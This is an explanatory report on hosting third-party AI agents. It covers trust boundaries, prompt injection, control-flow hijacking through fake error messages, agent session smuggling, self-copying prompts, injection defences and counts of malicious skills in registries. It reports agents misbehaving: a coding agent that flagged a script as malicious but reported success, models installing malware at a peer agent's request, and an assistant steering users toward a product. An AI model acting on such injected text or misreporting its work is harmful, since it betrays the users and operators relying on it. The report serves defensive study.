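# Hosting AI agents built by others: trust boundaries for orchestrators

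## What does it mean to host an agent you did not build?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses tools to work towards a goal. The term has no settled definition, but *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives a similar description. A tool is a function that the model can call, for example to read a file, search for flights or send an email. The model writes a request naming the operation and its parameters, ordinary software carries it out, and the result is added to the text that the model reads before its next step. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes this as a loop of planning, acting and observing. An agent's next action therefore depends on text it has just read, and outsiders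 write much of that text.

An orchestrator is software, usually driven by a language model, that divides a task, chooses agents for the parts and combines what they return. The platform is the organisation and system that run the orchestrator, and its policy envelope is the set of rules it enforces on everything that runs on it. Often the orchestrator's operator also built all the agents, as with some coding products that start their own worker agents to handle sub-tasks in parallel. A guest agent, or guest, is one that the orchestrator uses but the operator did not build. An outside developer wrote its instructions, picked its model and set its aims, and the operator may be unable to inspect any of these.

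In mid-2026 few organisations were connecting agents in this way. Reid and colleagues, who consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, found that companies each had several agents but rarely linked them deliberately, and that a growing number of agents were being sold as a service. A company can now buy an agent without the expertise to build or examine one.

A company might give its staff an assistant with access to mail, calendar and payments. When an employee asks it to arrange a trip to a conference in Singapore, the assistant acts as the orchestrator. It reads the dates from the calendar, hands the search to an outside vendor's travel-booking agent, and pays for the itinerary that the agent returns. The booking agent needs the dates, the destination, a budget and the traveller's details, but not the rest of the mailbox.

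### How the parts connect

Two open standards cover these connections. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. A host application such as the assistant opens a separate client for each outside server, and the server offers functions for the model to run and documents for it to read. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, connects agents to each other. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reduces it to four objects: a card in which an agent describes itself, a task with an identifier and a state, the messages between the two sides, and the artifacts that the task produces. The A2A Protocol's *A2A and MCP* describes a tool as having fixed inputs and outputs and predictable behavior, whereas an agent plans, keeps track of a longer job and may come back with questions. The assistant would use A2A to give the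 booking agent its task, and the booking agent would use MCP to query an airline's database. The platform still has to do its own security work under either standard. The MCP specification says that hosts must get the user's consent before running any tool and should distrust a tool's description unless it comes from a trusted server, but the protocol cannot enforce either rule.

### Three hosting arrangements

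A platform can load the vendor's work into its own agent, run the vendor's agent in a sandbox, or exchange messages with an agent that stays on the vendor's servers. These options differ in what the platform can see and stop.

The platform loads a plugin or a skill into its own agent. A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, for performing a kind of task. *AgentTrap* (2026), a study of harmful skills, lists other possible contents, including templates, reference files and service configuration. All of it becomes working context for an agent that can read files, run scripts, use logged-in browser sessions and write settings that persist into later tasks. The platform can read the whole package before installing it and log every action afterwards. Stopping a harmful action is harder, because the skill does not run as a separate agent that the platform could restrict.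 If the vendor's instructions lead the platform's agent to open an employee's mail, the log shows the agent opening mail, which it does routinely. A rule strict enough to block the skill would also block the agent, unless the platform runs the skill under narrower permissions, which more or less amounts to building a sandbox.

A sandbox is a closed environment in which a program can reach only the files, network addresses and tools that the operator has opened to it. In a sandbox, the booking agent runs on the platform as a separate program. According to the Frontier Model Forum, sandboxing, the range of accessible files and the policy on outgoing network traffic together determine what an agent can reach and whether data can leave. These controls are deterministic, so they hold regardless of what text the model has read. The platform can monitor each file access and connection, block any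 of them and shut the agent down. Monitoring shows the agent's behaviour but not the reasons for it, since the vendor may keep the agent's instructions and model closed. If the booking agent has to call a model on the vendor's servers, the platform must also open a network path to the vendor, and the agent can send other data over it.

When the vendor runs the booking agent, the platform sees very little of it. A2A assumes this arrangement. As Ghumare explains, the client receives a card, a task identifier and the states that the task passes through, but nothing about the agent's tools, memory, model or plan. The A2A Protocol's *What is A2A?* presents this opacity as a benefit because it protects intellectual property and lets companies cooperate without opening their systems to each other. But it also limits oversight. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out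 that an orchestrator cannot compel a commercial vendor's agent to reveal its reasoning or the checks it ran, however carefully the orchestrator records its own side. The platform controls only what it sends and how it uses the replies. Reid and colleagues observe that an organisation cannot unilaterally reverse a transfer of data across its boundary, so once the vendor has a passport number, the platform has to rely on contract and law to get it deleted.

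Being able to see more of a component does not give the platform more control over it. The skill is the easiest of these to read, but it runs with all of the assistant's access. The remote agent is almost impossible to inspect, but it starts with no access. The platform can keep it that way, or lose this advantage by giving it a password to the company calendar. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) takes the cautious approach for tools by keeping the full conversation with the host, giving each server only the context it needs, and specifying that no server should be able to see into another. The host is responsible for enforcing this.

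### Trust boundaries

In all these arrangements something passes between parties with different privileges. Lazer, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks*, who ran attacks on four such frameworks, define a trust boundary as a point where data, instructions or requests pass between components with different privileges or trust assumptions, so that the receiver has to assess for itself what authority they carry. They name three concerns at such a point:

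- Identity: who is making the request, and has anyone verified it? When a message arrives in the booking agent's name, the assistant needs some proof that the vendor's agent sent it.
- Authorization: which operations and resources are open to the requester? The booking agent may propose a fare. Whether it may charge the company card is a separate decision.
- Trust propagation: do the origin of information and the authority behind a request stay distinguishable as they move along? If the booking agent copies a paragraph from a hotel's website into its reply, the assistant should still be able to tell that the hotel wrote it.

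An orchestrator can easily lose track of how trust propagates, because an agent's reply often arrives as a single block of prose. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026), which deals with agents that shop and pay for people, places a trust boundary between each pair of parties: the user, the orchestrator, the remote service agent and the platform's infrastructure. It reports that orchestrators on current platforms accept content from the service agent and the infrastructure without cryptographically checking that it is intact. An orchestrator can also be exposed before the hosted agent does any work, because it reads agent cards to choose an agent. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) places the boundary at the moment the card's text enters the orchestrator's context.

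### Prompt injection and least privilege

Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that the agent treats as an instruction, although the text's author had no right to give one. Language models are vulnerable to it because their architecture has no hard barrier between instructions and data. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains that the operator's instructions and outside data, such as web pages, emails and tool results, enter the model as one sequence of tokens (small units of text) and pass through the same layers. Developers train models to prioritize some sources over others, but the models may fail to do so.

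An injection is direct when the user types it and indirect when it sits in material that the agent retrieves. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an email from an unknown sender with hidden instructions to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. An agent may read such an instruction and ignore it, so an injection can be present without the attack succeeding. Some web pages already carry instructions for AI systems. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) examined such pages and found about 70% of the instructions in parts of the page that browsers do not display. Some were written to disrupt AI systems or improve a reputation, others to protect content from copying or to detect bots. A booking agent that reads hotel websites all day will probably encounter such instructions.

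How much harm a successful injection does depends on what the agent can access. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) argues that an attacker can induce an agent with access to outside email to send documents away, but not an agent without that access, whatever text it has read. This is the reasoning behind least privilege, the old security rule that a program should get only the access its task strictly requires. The Frontier Model Forum highlights the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside. Removing any one of the three prevents the email attack. The company assistant has all three through its mail account alone and needs them for ordinary work, so least privilege can reduce the danger here but not remove it.

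### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Programs that need broad access caused trouble well before AI. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. Tymshare also had the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file in SYSX, so it gave the compiler a licence to write to files in that directory.

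The billing records were in that directory too. A user learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the file, destroying the billing information.

The user had no right to touch the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler running with authority from two sources, the user who started it and the licence from Tymshare, with no way to tell the operating system which one it meant to use for which job. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. The licence was ambient authority, which a program has because of who it runs as and uses without naming it in the request.

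The obvious fixes all failed. The compiler could not refuse files in other directories, because users had good reasons to name them, and it could not refuse the billing file by name unless somebody updated the compiler each time a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare added a system call that let a program declare which of two authorities it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy proposed that the user pass the compiler a capability instead of a file name. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies the file and permits writing to it.

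The company assistant is in much the same position as the compiler. Its access to payments comes from the company, but the details of each payment come from the booking agent. Suppose the itinerary includes a line requesting a deposit to some account. The booking agent cannot make the payment itself, but if the assistant submits it, a payment system that checks only who is asking will allow it because the assistant is authorised. The assistant is also easier to misuse than the compiler. Hardy's user had to find an input that the compiler would accept as a file name, whereas a language model may take any passage it reads as an instruction.

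### Three kinds of guest

Suppose the booking agent proposes a hotel at twice the usual price. This has at least three possible explanations, which call for different responses.

The agent may be honest but have read poisoned input. The hotel's page contained hidden text telling AI systems that every other hotel was full, and the agent repeated the claim. The agent's vendor did nothing wrong and would want to know about the hidden text.

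The agent may be malicious by design, with the inflated price going to whoever built it. An attacker can register a domain and publish an agent card for such an agent, and *We Have All the Cards* rates this as a low-barrier threat because it requires no break-in. It also describes an attacker who takes over a legitimate provider's domain and replaces the card there, exploiting the trust that provider gained when the platform vetted it. The attackers that *AgentTrap* models try to make the harmful step in a malicious skill look like a normal part of the job.

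An agent may serve its developer as well as the user. For example, a booking agent may rank a hotel higher because the hotel pays the developer a commission. The room exists, the price is within budget, and the agent has stayed within its permissions. Reid and colleagues call such situations mixed-motive, meaning that both sides want the task to succeed but differ over who gets the value from it.

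These cases can overlap. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let an outside provider add instructions to the content about its own product and changed nothing else. The assistant had no commercial aim of its own, but it began to favour the product and used what it legitimately knew about the user to justify the choice. Simulated users, played by six different models, accepted the product more often in every environment tested, though it is not yet known how far real people would go along. In this experiment, poisoned input led to divided service even though the agent's developer had no stake in the sale.

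A defence against one kind of guest may do nothing about another. Verifying the vendor's identity makes impersonation harder and gives the company someone to hold responsible, but an honest agent with poisoned input passes the check, and so does an agent that earns commissions. Training an agent to resist injected instructions protects an honest guest, but a malicious developer has no reason to do it. Permission limits are the most general of these measures because they apply to every guest and cap the damage any of them can do. However, Muruaga's system of such limits does not aim to stop an agent from picking a poor option among those it is allowed to pick, and this is what the agent that earns commissions does. To catch it, the company would have to compare the booking agent's prices with those from another source, but that would miss a booking agent that quotes fair prices and sells the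 passport details.

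## How can one agent's message take over another?

When the booking agent replies to the company assistant, some of the reply is plainly data, such as a fare or a departure time. Other parts are requests, and the assistant should act on some of them. The booking agent may ask for the traveller's date of birth, warn that a fare expires in ten minutes, or report that the airline's site rejected the search and needs the dates in another format. The assistant could not finish the job if it ignored all such requests, but if it obeyed them all, the booking agent could use the assistant's permissions as its own.

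*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) distinguishes the data that agents exchange from metadata, which is information about how the work is going, such as status reports, error messages and progress updates. Orchestrators rely on metadata to decide what happens next. A false fare usually affects only the answer, but a false error message can change which agent runs next and with which permissions. Error messages are especially influential because a good orchestrator tries to recover from errors, and the message often includes a suggested fix.

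Agent cards can carry instructions too, as Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) demonstrates with a malicious remote agent.

### Control-flow hijacking

Triedman and colleagues represent a multi-agent system as a directed graph (A, C). The vertices A₁ to Aₙ are agents, each a language model with tools, and the edges C are the connections between them. A run of the system is an action trace, a list of actions in which the output of each one helps to decide which agent acts next and what it does. If some agent reads an outside document *d* along the way, the trace looks like this:

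A₁ → A₂ → … → Aₙ(*d*) → the rest of the task

The attacker supplies a different document, *d′*. Every action up to the reading stays as it was, and the attacker's own list of actions replaces everything after it:

A₁ → A₂ → … → Aₙ(*d′*) → the attacker's trace

One agent's message can take over another through control-flow hijacking. In the simplest example, a user asks to see the contents of a text file. The orchestrator sends the file-reading agent, which finds what looks like a permission error saying that the file will open only if someone runs it as a program. The file agent reports this back, and the orchestrator gives the file to the agent that runs code. Each agent does its ordinary job, but the sequence of steps causes harm. This is another case of Hardy's confused deputy. The orchestrator would have reason to doubt text from a stranger, but it receives this text as a status report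 from its own file agent.

The experiments used three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with near-default settings. Triedman and colleagues tested three of AutoGen's methods for coordinating agents. Magentic-One has a central orchestrator that keeps a written ledger of the task, Selector has a central orchestrator without a ledger, and Round-Robin calls the agents in a fixed order. In the main attack, the user asked the system to look at a web page, which led it to download and run a file. The file contained a short script that would give the attacker remote control of the machine, but the researchers altered the code-running agent to record a success instead of executing the script. They combined three styles of false error with two wordings of the user's request and ran each combination ten times, for 60 runs per pairing of orchestrator and model.

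| Framework and orchestrator | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 67% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | 70% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 77% |
| CrewAI, default | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested | 53% |
| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 49% |

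The last column averages the rates for the individual models. The paper gives a range of 45 to 64%, but its averages for AutoGen match the per-model results of a different attack, which used a local file, so the two sets appear to be swapped.

GPT-4o never ran the malicious code when the user asked for it directly, and it refused in 72% of those trials. But systems built on GPT-4o ran it in 58 to 90% of trials when the request came through a web page and a false error. Older injection templates, which tell the model to abandon its task for another, succeeded at most 1% of the time. A vendor that tests only the model, using direct requests and older injections, could therefore report excellent results for a system that is easy to hijack.

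In the logged runs, an agent that judged something dangerous had no dependable way of passing that judgement to the agent that acted. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the script as malicious and wrote warnings beside the code, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then told it to run the code. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused, but the file agent then wrote a similar script with a comment that nobody should execute it, and the code-running agent executed it.

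A more capable orchestrator did not help either. In CrewAI, with GPT-4o as the subordinate agent, the web attack that stole data through a longer chain of steps succeeded 27% of the time with a GPT-4o orchestrator and 18% with the weaker GPT-4o-mini. Triedman and colleagues suggest that more advanced orchestrators carry out multi-step attacks more reliably, as they do other multi-step work.

These results are for models from 2024, and newer ones resist injection much better. The study also assumes that every agent is honest and that the attacker controls only a page or file that one of them reads. This is the mildest case for a platform that hosts agents built by others.

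### What a hostile guest adds

A hostile agent can read the orchestrator's reply and change its approach, which a poisoned web page with fixed text can't do. A2A lets a remote agent ask questions during a task, and earlier messages stay in the session's history. In 2025, Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed how a remote agent could misuse this in an attack the team named agent session smuggling. The remote agent accepts a legitimate request, then slips further requests into the session before returning the answer the user wanted.

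The company built two demonstrations with a financial assistant as the client and a malicious research assistant as the remote agent. In the first, the user asked for a market news briefing. The research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking clarifying questions, and the financial assistant gradually disclosed its instructions, its tool descriptions and its earlier conversation with the user. In the second, the research assistant presented extra steps as requirements for processing the request, and the financial assistant bought ten shares the user had not requested. An ordinary chat window would have shown the user only the news summary.

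The demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but Palo Alto Networks doesn't report how often it works. The company had not seen attackers use it in practice. It does not blame A2A, since any protocol that keeps conversation history allows the same attack. The trip to Singapore would give a malicious booking agent many chances to try it, because a booking agent has good reasons to ask about dates, passports, loyalty numbers and who else is travelling, and no single question need look out of place.

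A message can also affect an agent after the session ends. *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a demonstration in which a web page leads a browsing agent to save a false user preference about what to do when it finds code in a page. The harm occurs later, when the user sends the agent to another page and it follows the saved preference, passing the code there to an agent that runs it. Ending the first conversation would not have prevented this, because the false preference was already saved in memory.

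An injected instruction can also include an order to repeat it, so that each agent it reaches copies it into its own output. Triedman and colleagues describe two studies of such self-copying prompts. Lee and Tiwari found in 2024 that the prompts led systems running on GPT-4o to take harmful actions, such as sending data out or writing scams, more than 80% of the time. Cohen and colleagues simulated a company's email system in which each mailbox had an assistant that retrieved old messages to help write new ones. The prompt spread when assistants copied it into their replies, and how well it worked depended on the model and on how the assistants retrieved mail. On a platform with several guest agents, the orchestrator can also spread the prompt. Even if the booking agent has no connection to the expenses agent, the orchestrator may paste the booking agent's text into the expenses agent's task,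 and the expenses agent then receives that text as a message from the orchestrator.

### Do models trust their peers too much?

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether a model will do for another agent what it refuses to do for a person. They tried three ways of getting each of 18 models available in mid-2025 to install malware. In the first test, a user gave the agent the malicious command directly. In the second, they hid the command in a document that the agent would retrieve while answering an innocent question. In the third, one agent in a two-agent system retrieved the same kind of document and passed the command to a partner with terminal access.

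The direct request worked on 17 of the 18 models, the hidden text on 15, and the request from a partner agent on all 18. In the two tests with hidden text, every model that ran the malware also answered the user's question correctly, so the user had no sign that anything was wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 each resisted at least one of the other tests but complied when a partner agent asked. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy and apply weaker safety rules to their requests.

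The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. A model counts as vulnerable if it ran the malware once in up to 18 trials (six prompts with three runs each), so "100%" means that every model failed at least once. Only Llama 4 had refused the user's direct request in every trial, so only one model can be used to compare a user with a peer. The partner's role also differed from that of the agent in the earlier tests, because its only job was to carry out instructions and return the output. A model in that role might run a bare command no matter who sent it. To isolate trust in peers, an experimenter would have to keep the role and wording the same and change only the named sender.

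Even the narrower conclusion is a problem for an orchestrator's operator. A model that the operator has seen refuse an instruction in one role may follow it in another, and many systems include a worker whose only job is to execute what it is given.

### Attack rates in a six-agent system

*Beyond Single-Model Injection*, a threat model from September 2026, gives rates for individual attempts. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, built a system of six agents that analyses financial documents, with an orchestrator and specialists for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. They defined 14 ways to attack it, wrote 50 malicious inputs for each, and sorted the attacks by the route that the text takes:

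- Direct injection comes from the user's input to the orchestrator and succeeded 19% of the time.
- Indirect injection comes from what tools return, such as documents and database responses, and succeeded 43% of the time.
- Injection between agents travels in their messages to each other and succeeded 31% of the time.
- Cascading injection goes after the orchestrator's own coordination, for example its choice of agents or its decision to stop, and succeeded 28% of the time.

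The 31% success rate varied by method. Replies with embedded instructions succeeded most often, at 36%, followed by messages formatted to look as though they came from the system itself, at 34%. Long replies that pushed the receiver's original instructions out of the text it could still read succeeded 28% of the time, and requests that drew in agents from outside the planned chain succeeded 26% of the time.

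In this study, agents were less likely to follow a bad instruction from another agent than one in a document. This seems to conflict with the idea that models trust other agents most, but the two studies measure success too differently for either to refute the other. Paul and Nandy tested each attack on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B and report the highest of the three rates. Their paper is recent but the models are old, so the numbers are more useful for comparing attack routes and defences than for predicting how often a current system will fail.

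They then added four defences, first one at a time and then together. The table shows how often attacks still succeeded.

| Defence | Direct | Tool output | Between agents | Cascading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages with a record of origin | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Filtering at every agent's boundary | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tool access limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
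| Detection of unusual message patterns | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report an overall rate of 4.2% with all four defences, although their category figures average about 3.2%. The defences added 225 milliseconds to a 4.8-second run. No single defence covered every route. Signing did not reduce attacks through tool output, and filtering did not reduce attacks through messages between agents, even though every such message passed through the filter.

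The fall from 31% to 2.8% may not carry over to a platform with guests, because it assumes an attacker who controls some of what the agents read but none of the agents, as in the work of Triedman and colleagues. Against that attacker, a signature exposes a message that no real agent sent. But a booking agent that repeats instructions from a poisoned hotel page will sign its reply with its own valid key, and so will a booking agent built to deceive. The record of origin might still help, because it lists who contributed to a message, but Paul and Nandy tested it only together with signing. Checking that the key belongs to the vendor is a separate identity problem.

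### Ranking, marking and filtering

Developers can also train the model to rank instructions by source. In the usual scheme, the operator's instructions come first, the user's next, and text from tools and web pages last. Developers train the model on examples where instructions from two sources conflict, and reward it for following the higher-ranked source. Wallace and colleagues set out this instruction hierarchy in 2024. More recently, *IH-Challenge* (2026) offers a training dataset for improving the ranking in frontier models, and *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) deals with diagnosing and repairing its failures in reasoning models.

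A guest agent is hard to place in such a ranking. It should rank above a web page, because the orchestrator chose it and needs to answer its questions, but it should have no authority over the orchestrator's other work. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) addresses agents that must rank many kinds of source. With more tiers, a platform could, for example, rank a vetted vendor above an unknown one and both below the employee.

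Ranking instructions also helps only when they conflict, and a skilful attack avoids creating a conflict. The false error in the hijacking experiments suggested a way to do what the user had asked, without contradicting the user, so putting the user first gave the orchestrator a reason to accept it. To reject it, the orchestrator would have to recognise that the proposed method is dangerous, which has little to do with rank.

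Marking provenance means labelling text with its source, for use by the model or the software around it. Triedman and colleagues list several methods that they did not test, including enclosing tool output in random strings, encoding it so that it looks unlike an instruction, and tagging what other agents wrote. If only the model reads the label, the label is just more input text and may not affect what the model does. Trail of Bits recommends that ordinary software keep the record instead. Each input would carry its source, each agent that handled it would add an entry, and the framework would block forbidden steps, such as running code because of text from a web page. This check works regardless of how the model responds to the labels, but the operator has to know in advance which steps to forbid. It works best when the guest returns structured fields, because a model that summarises three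 sources in one paragraph mixes them together. Some designs go further and keep untrusted text away from the planning model altogether.

Filters are meant to detect an injection before the model reads it. They make attacks succeed less often, as Paul and Nandy's did for tool output, but they cover only the places where the designer expects trouble. In one Trail of Bits demonstration, the browsing agent has a tool that checks web content for malicious instructions, but the attack succeeds because the instruction is in the web address, which the tool does not check. A platform that hosts guest agents receives text in cards, task states, error fields, file names and artifacts as well as in replies. The platform cannot rely on the guest to do the filtering, since a manipulated agent may report that everything is clean. Trail of Bits therefore places such checks in the orchestration layer.

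Palo Alto Networks proposes a filter for whole conversations, which compares each remote request with the user's original aim and ends the session if they diverge. The filter would probably have caught the share purchase, which had nothing to do with market news. It would be less useful against a booking agent that collects passport details, because collecting them is part of booking a flight.

### Low averages and repeated attempts

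Current models are much harder to inject than those in the experiments above. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), which describes the model's pre-release tests, reports no successful attacks on its browser agents in 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, describes the model as Anthropic's most robust yet on an external benchmark of indirect injection.

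These are large improvements, and a platform should take them, but they don't measure a guest agent's chance of a successful attack. Anthropic's own injection tests in the September card cover coding, computer use and browser use, but not long conversations with another company's agent. The same card reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5. A hostile guest would make this kind of claim, for instance that the employee has already approved the deposit.

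Attack success also varies with the setting. VentureBeat, citing the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reports that an attack failed in all 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

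If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time in late 2025. At that rate, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and more than 99% for 100, but Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%. Retrying helped the attacker a great deal, but less than predicted, presumably because attacks succeeded quickly in some situations and failed every time in others.

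The same arithmetic gives a rough ceiling for Opus 5. A success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts would grow to about 24% within 200 if the attempts were independent, and to less if attacks can never succeed in some situations. The ceiling applies only to an attacker who repeats the same kind of attempt without learning from it. In the browser tests, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, which is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, even if the scenarios are a fair sample of what attackers will try.

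A hostile guest can retry its attack with each task the platform sends and several times within each session, and it sees how the assistant responded to the last message. If the assistant runs on a commercial model, the guest's developer can rent the same model and practise in private until something works, so that the platform's logs contain only the successful attempt. Paul and Nandy refined their malicious inputs against the agents' written instructions but then kept the set fixed, and they acknowledge that an attacker who adapts may do better. They cite a review of 78 studies in which adaptive attackers got past leading defences more than 85% of the time.

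Repeated attempts help the attacker much less when the model does not make the decision. Palo Alto Networks considers human approval the most effective defence for sensitive actions, provided the request reaches the person through a channel the model cannot influence. If the company's payment system holds each payment to a new payee until the employee confirms the name and amount on a separate screen, the guest's two-hundredth message faces the same check as its first. The guest could still succeed if the employee, after many such requests, approves one without reading it.

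## What have plugin marketplaces shown about vetting guests before admission?

A company can also inspect a guest before deciding whether to install it. Marketplaces for software add-ons have done this for years, with mixed results. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, a study of malicious skills, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite research on browser extensions. One team found 4,410 extensions that stole search queries, and another found that half of the vulnerable extensions in Chrome's store had no fix two years after disclosure.

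ChatGPT plugins, which let the model call outside services, followed in 2023. That year, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner described how plugins, users and the platform could attack one another, and found live plugins that showed the potential for such attacks. OpenAI later opened the GPT Store, where users publish customised versions of ChatGPT. According to Liu and colleagues, Shen and colleagues examined 755,297 of these and found that 2,051 (0.27%) broke policy, for example by leaking private data. Custom GPTs run on a server, so a bad one does not start with access to the files on the user's computer.

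### Instructions and code in one package

A skill usually does start with that access, because it runs on the user's machine with the user's full privileges. At first the agent sees only the skill's name and a short description. When a request matches the description, the agent reads the rest, follows the written instructions and runs any scripts they call for. An attacker can therefore write the attack as code or as plain English. One email skill in the study told agents to copy an outside address on messages to several recipients, without telling the user or asking permission. A scanner that looks for malicious code would probably miss this, since the skill is meant to send email.

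Liu and colleagues catalogued 632 weaknesses in malicious skills and found 84% of them in the instruction file and only 8.5% in scripts. Attacks on the agent's judgement made up only a third of the total. Many of the weaknesses in the instruction file were ordinary malware techniques, such as a command for the agent to download and run a remote script.

Defences against prompt injection help less with skills than with web pages. Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, point out that these defences depend on separating trusted instructions from untrusted data. A skill consists of an outsider's instructions, so a harmful line has the same standing as the legitimate ones around it. They tested an existing detector that looks for text that draws a model's attention the way an instruction would, and it scored 0.56 on a scale where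 0.5 is guessing.

### From 98,380 skills to 157

Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two community registries that mostly index packages on GitHub and do not vet them. They first used static analysis, which examines a package without running it. They matched the scripts and instructions against patterns for behaviour such as collecting passwords, and used GPT-5.2 to check the instructions for attempts to override the user or hide directives. This flagged 4,287 skills, or 4.4%.

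The researchers then ran every flagged skill in a sandbox for up to 60 seconds. They planted fake passwords and keys there and recorded what the skill read and which addresses it contacted. Of the flagged skills, 762 did something suspicious, such as sending the fake keys to an outside server. Two of the researchers read the logs and code for each one and counted it as malicious only if both thought it was at least probably malicious. They confirmed 157, or 0.16% of the collection. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools with security functions, such as password managers. The registries' maintainers later removed or delisted all 157.

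The study sorts most of the confirmed skills into two types. The 110 "Data Thieves" download and run remote scripts, usually to steal passwords and keys. The 16 "Agent Hijackers" contain instructions meant to override the agent's safety rules or the user's wishes. Only eight skills do both, far fewer than expected by chance, and the remaining 23 do neither.

A single actor published 85 of the 157 skills, or 54.1%. Each impersonated a different brand, and all shared 26 identical lines, including an assurance that the user's credentials are never transmitted. At least 75 of the 110 Data Thieves must come from this actor, because 83 of its skills download remote scripts and at most eight of those can be hybrids. Much of the sharp division between the two types therefore comes from one template. The practical advice still holds, because a monitor for code execution would miss a skill that works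 by persuasion.

The 0.16% figure is a minimum. The static step cleared 94,093 skills, and the researchers ran only about 150 of them, as harmless examples for a test set. They therefore didn't count any malicious skill that matched none of the patterns, waited more than a minute before acting, or acted only after checking that it was on a real company machine.

The researchers also reviewed 413 of the 4,130 flagged skills that they had not confirmed as malicious, and found dormant triggers in 93.2%. If all such skills were malicious, the total would be about 4,000, or 4% of the collection. The researchers call them dormant malware in the appendix but describe them more cautiously in the main text, and a conditional trigger is weak evidence of intent. The true share of malicious skills in these registries is probably above 0.16%, but the study doesn't establish by how much.

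### Where the 20% figure comes from

A much higher figure has been reported for ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) repeats that ClawHub held over 800 malicious skills, roughly 20% of the registry, and credits a Cisco blog post from March. The figure appears to come from the security company Bitdefender's *Technical Advisory* (2026), which dates from February, judging by its contents. Bitdefender's scanner had found "almost 900" malicious skills, nearly 20% of the packages, when OpenClaw had about 5,000 third-party skills. A later passage in the advisory says "more than 800". Bitdefender studied about 400 of these closely.

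Palo Alto Networks cites another Bitdefender figure, about 17%, but IT Brief New Zealand notes that the company did not disclose how many skills it analysed.

Other counts of ClawHub from the same months give very different shares. In *ClawHavoc* (2026), Koi, another security firm, first reported 341 malicious skills and then, on 16 February, 824. In *From Instructions to Exploits*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned a copy of the registry from 20 April and confirmed 627 malicious skills after running the flagged ones and reviewing them by hand. Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, reports a count by the security company ESET for skills in public repositories generally.

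| Count | Where | Skills | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, January | skills.rest, skillsmp.com | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| Koi, first count | ClawHub | 2,857 | 341 | 12% |
| Bitdefender, February | ClawHub | about 5,000 | almost 900 | nearly 20% |
| Koi, 16 February | ClawHub | over 10,700 | 824 | 8% |
| Zhao and colleagues, April | ClawHub | 66,157 | 627 | 0.95% |
| Palmer, on ESET, first half of 2026 | public repositories | 900,000 | over 3,000 | 0.3% |

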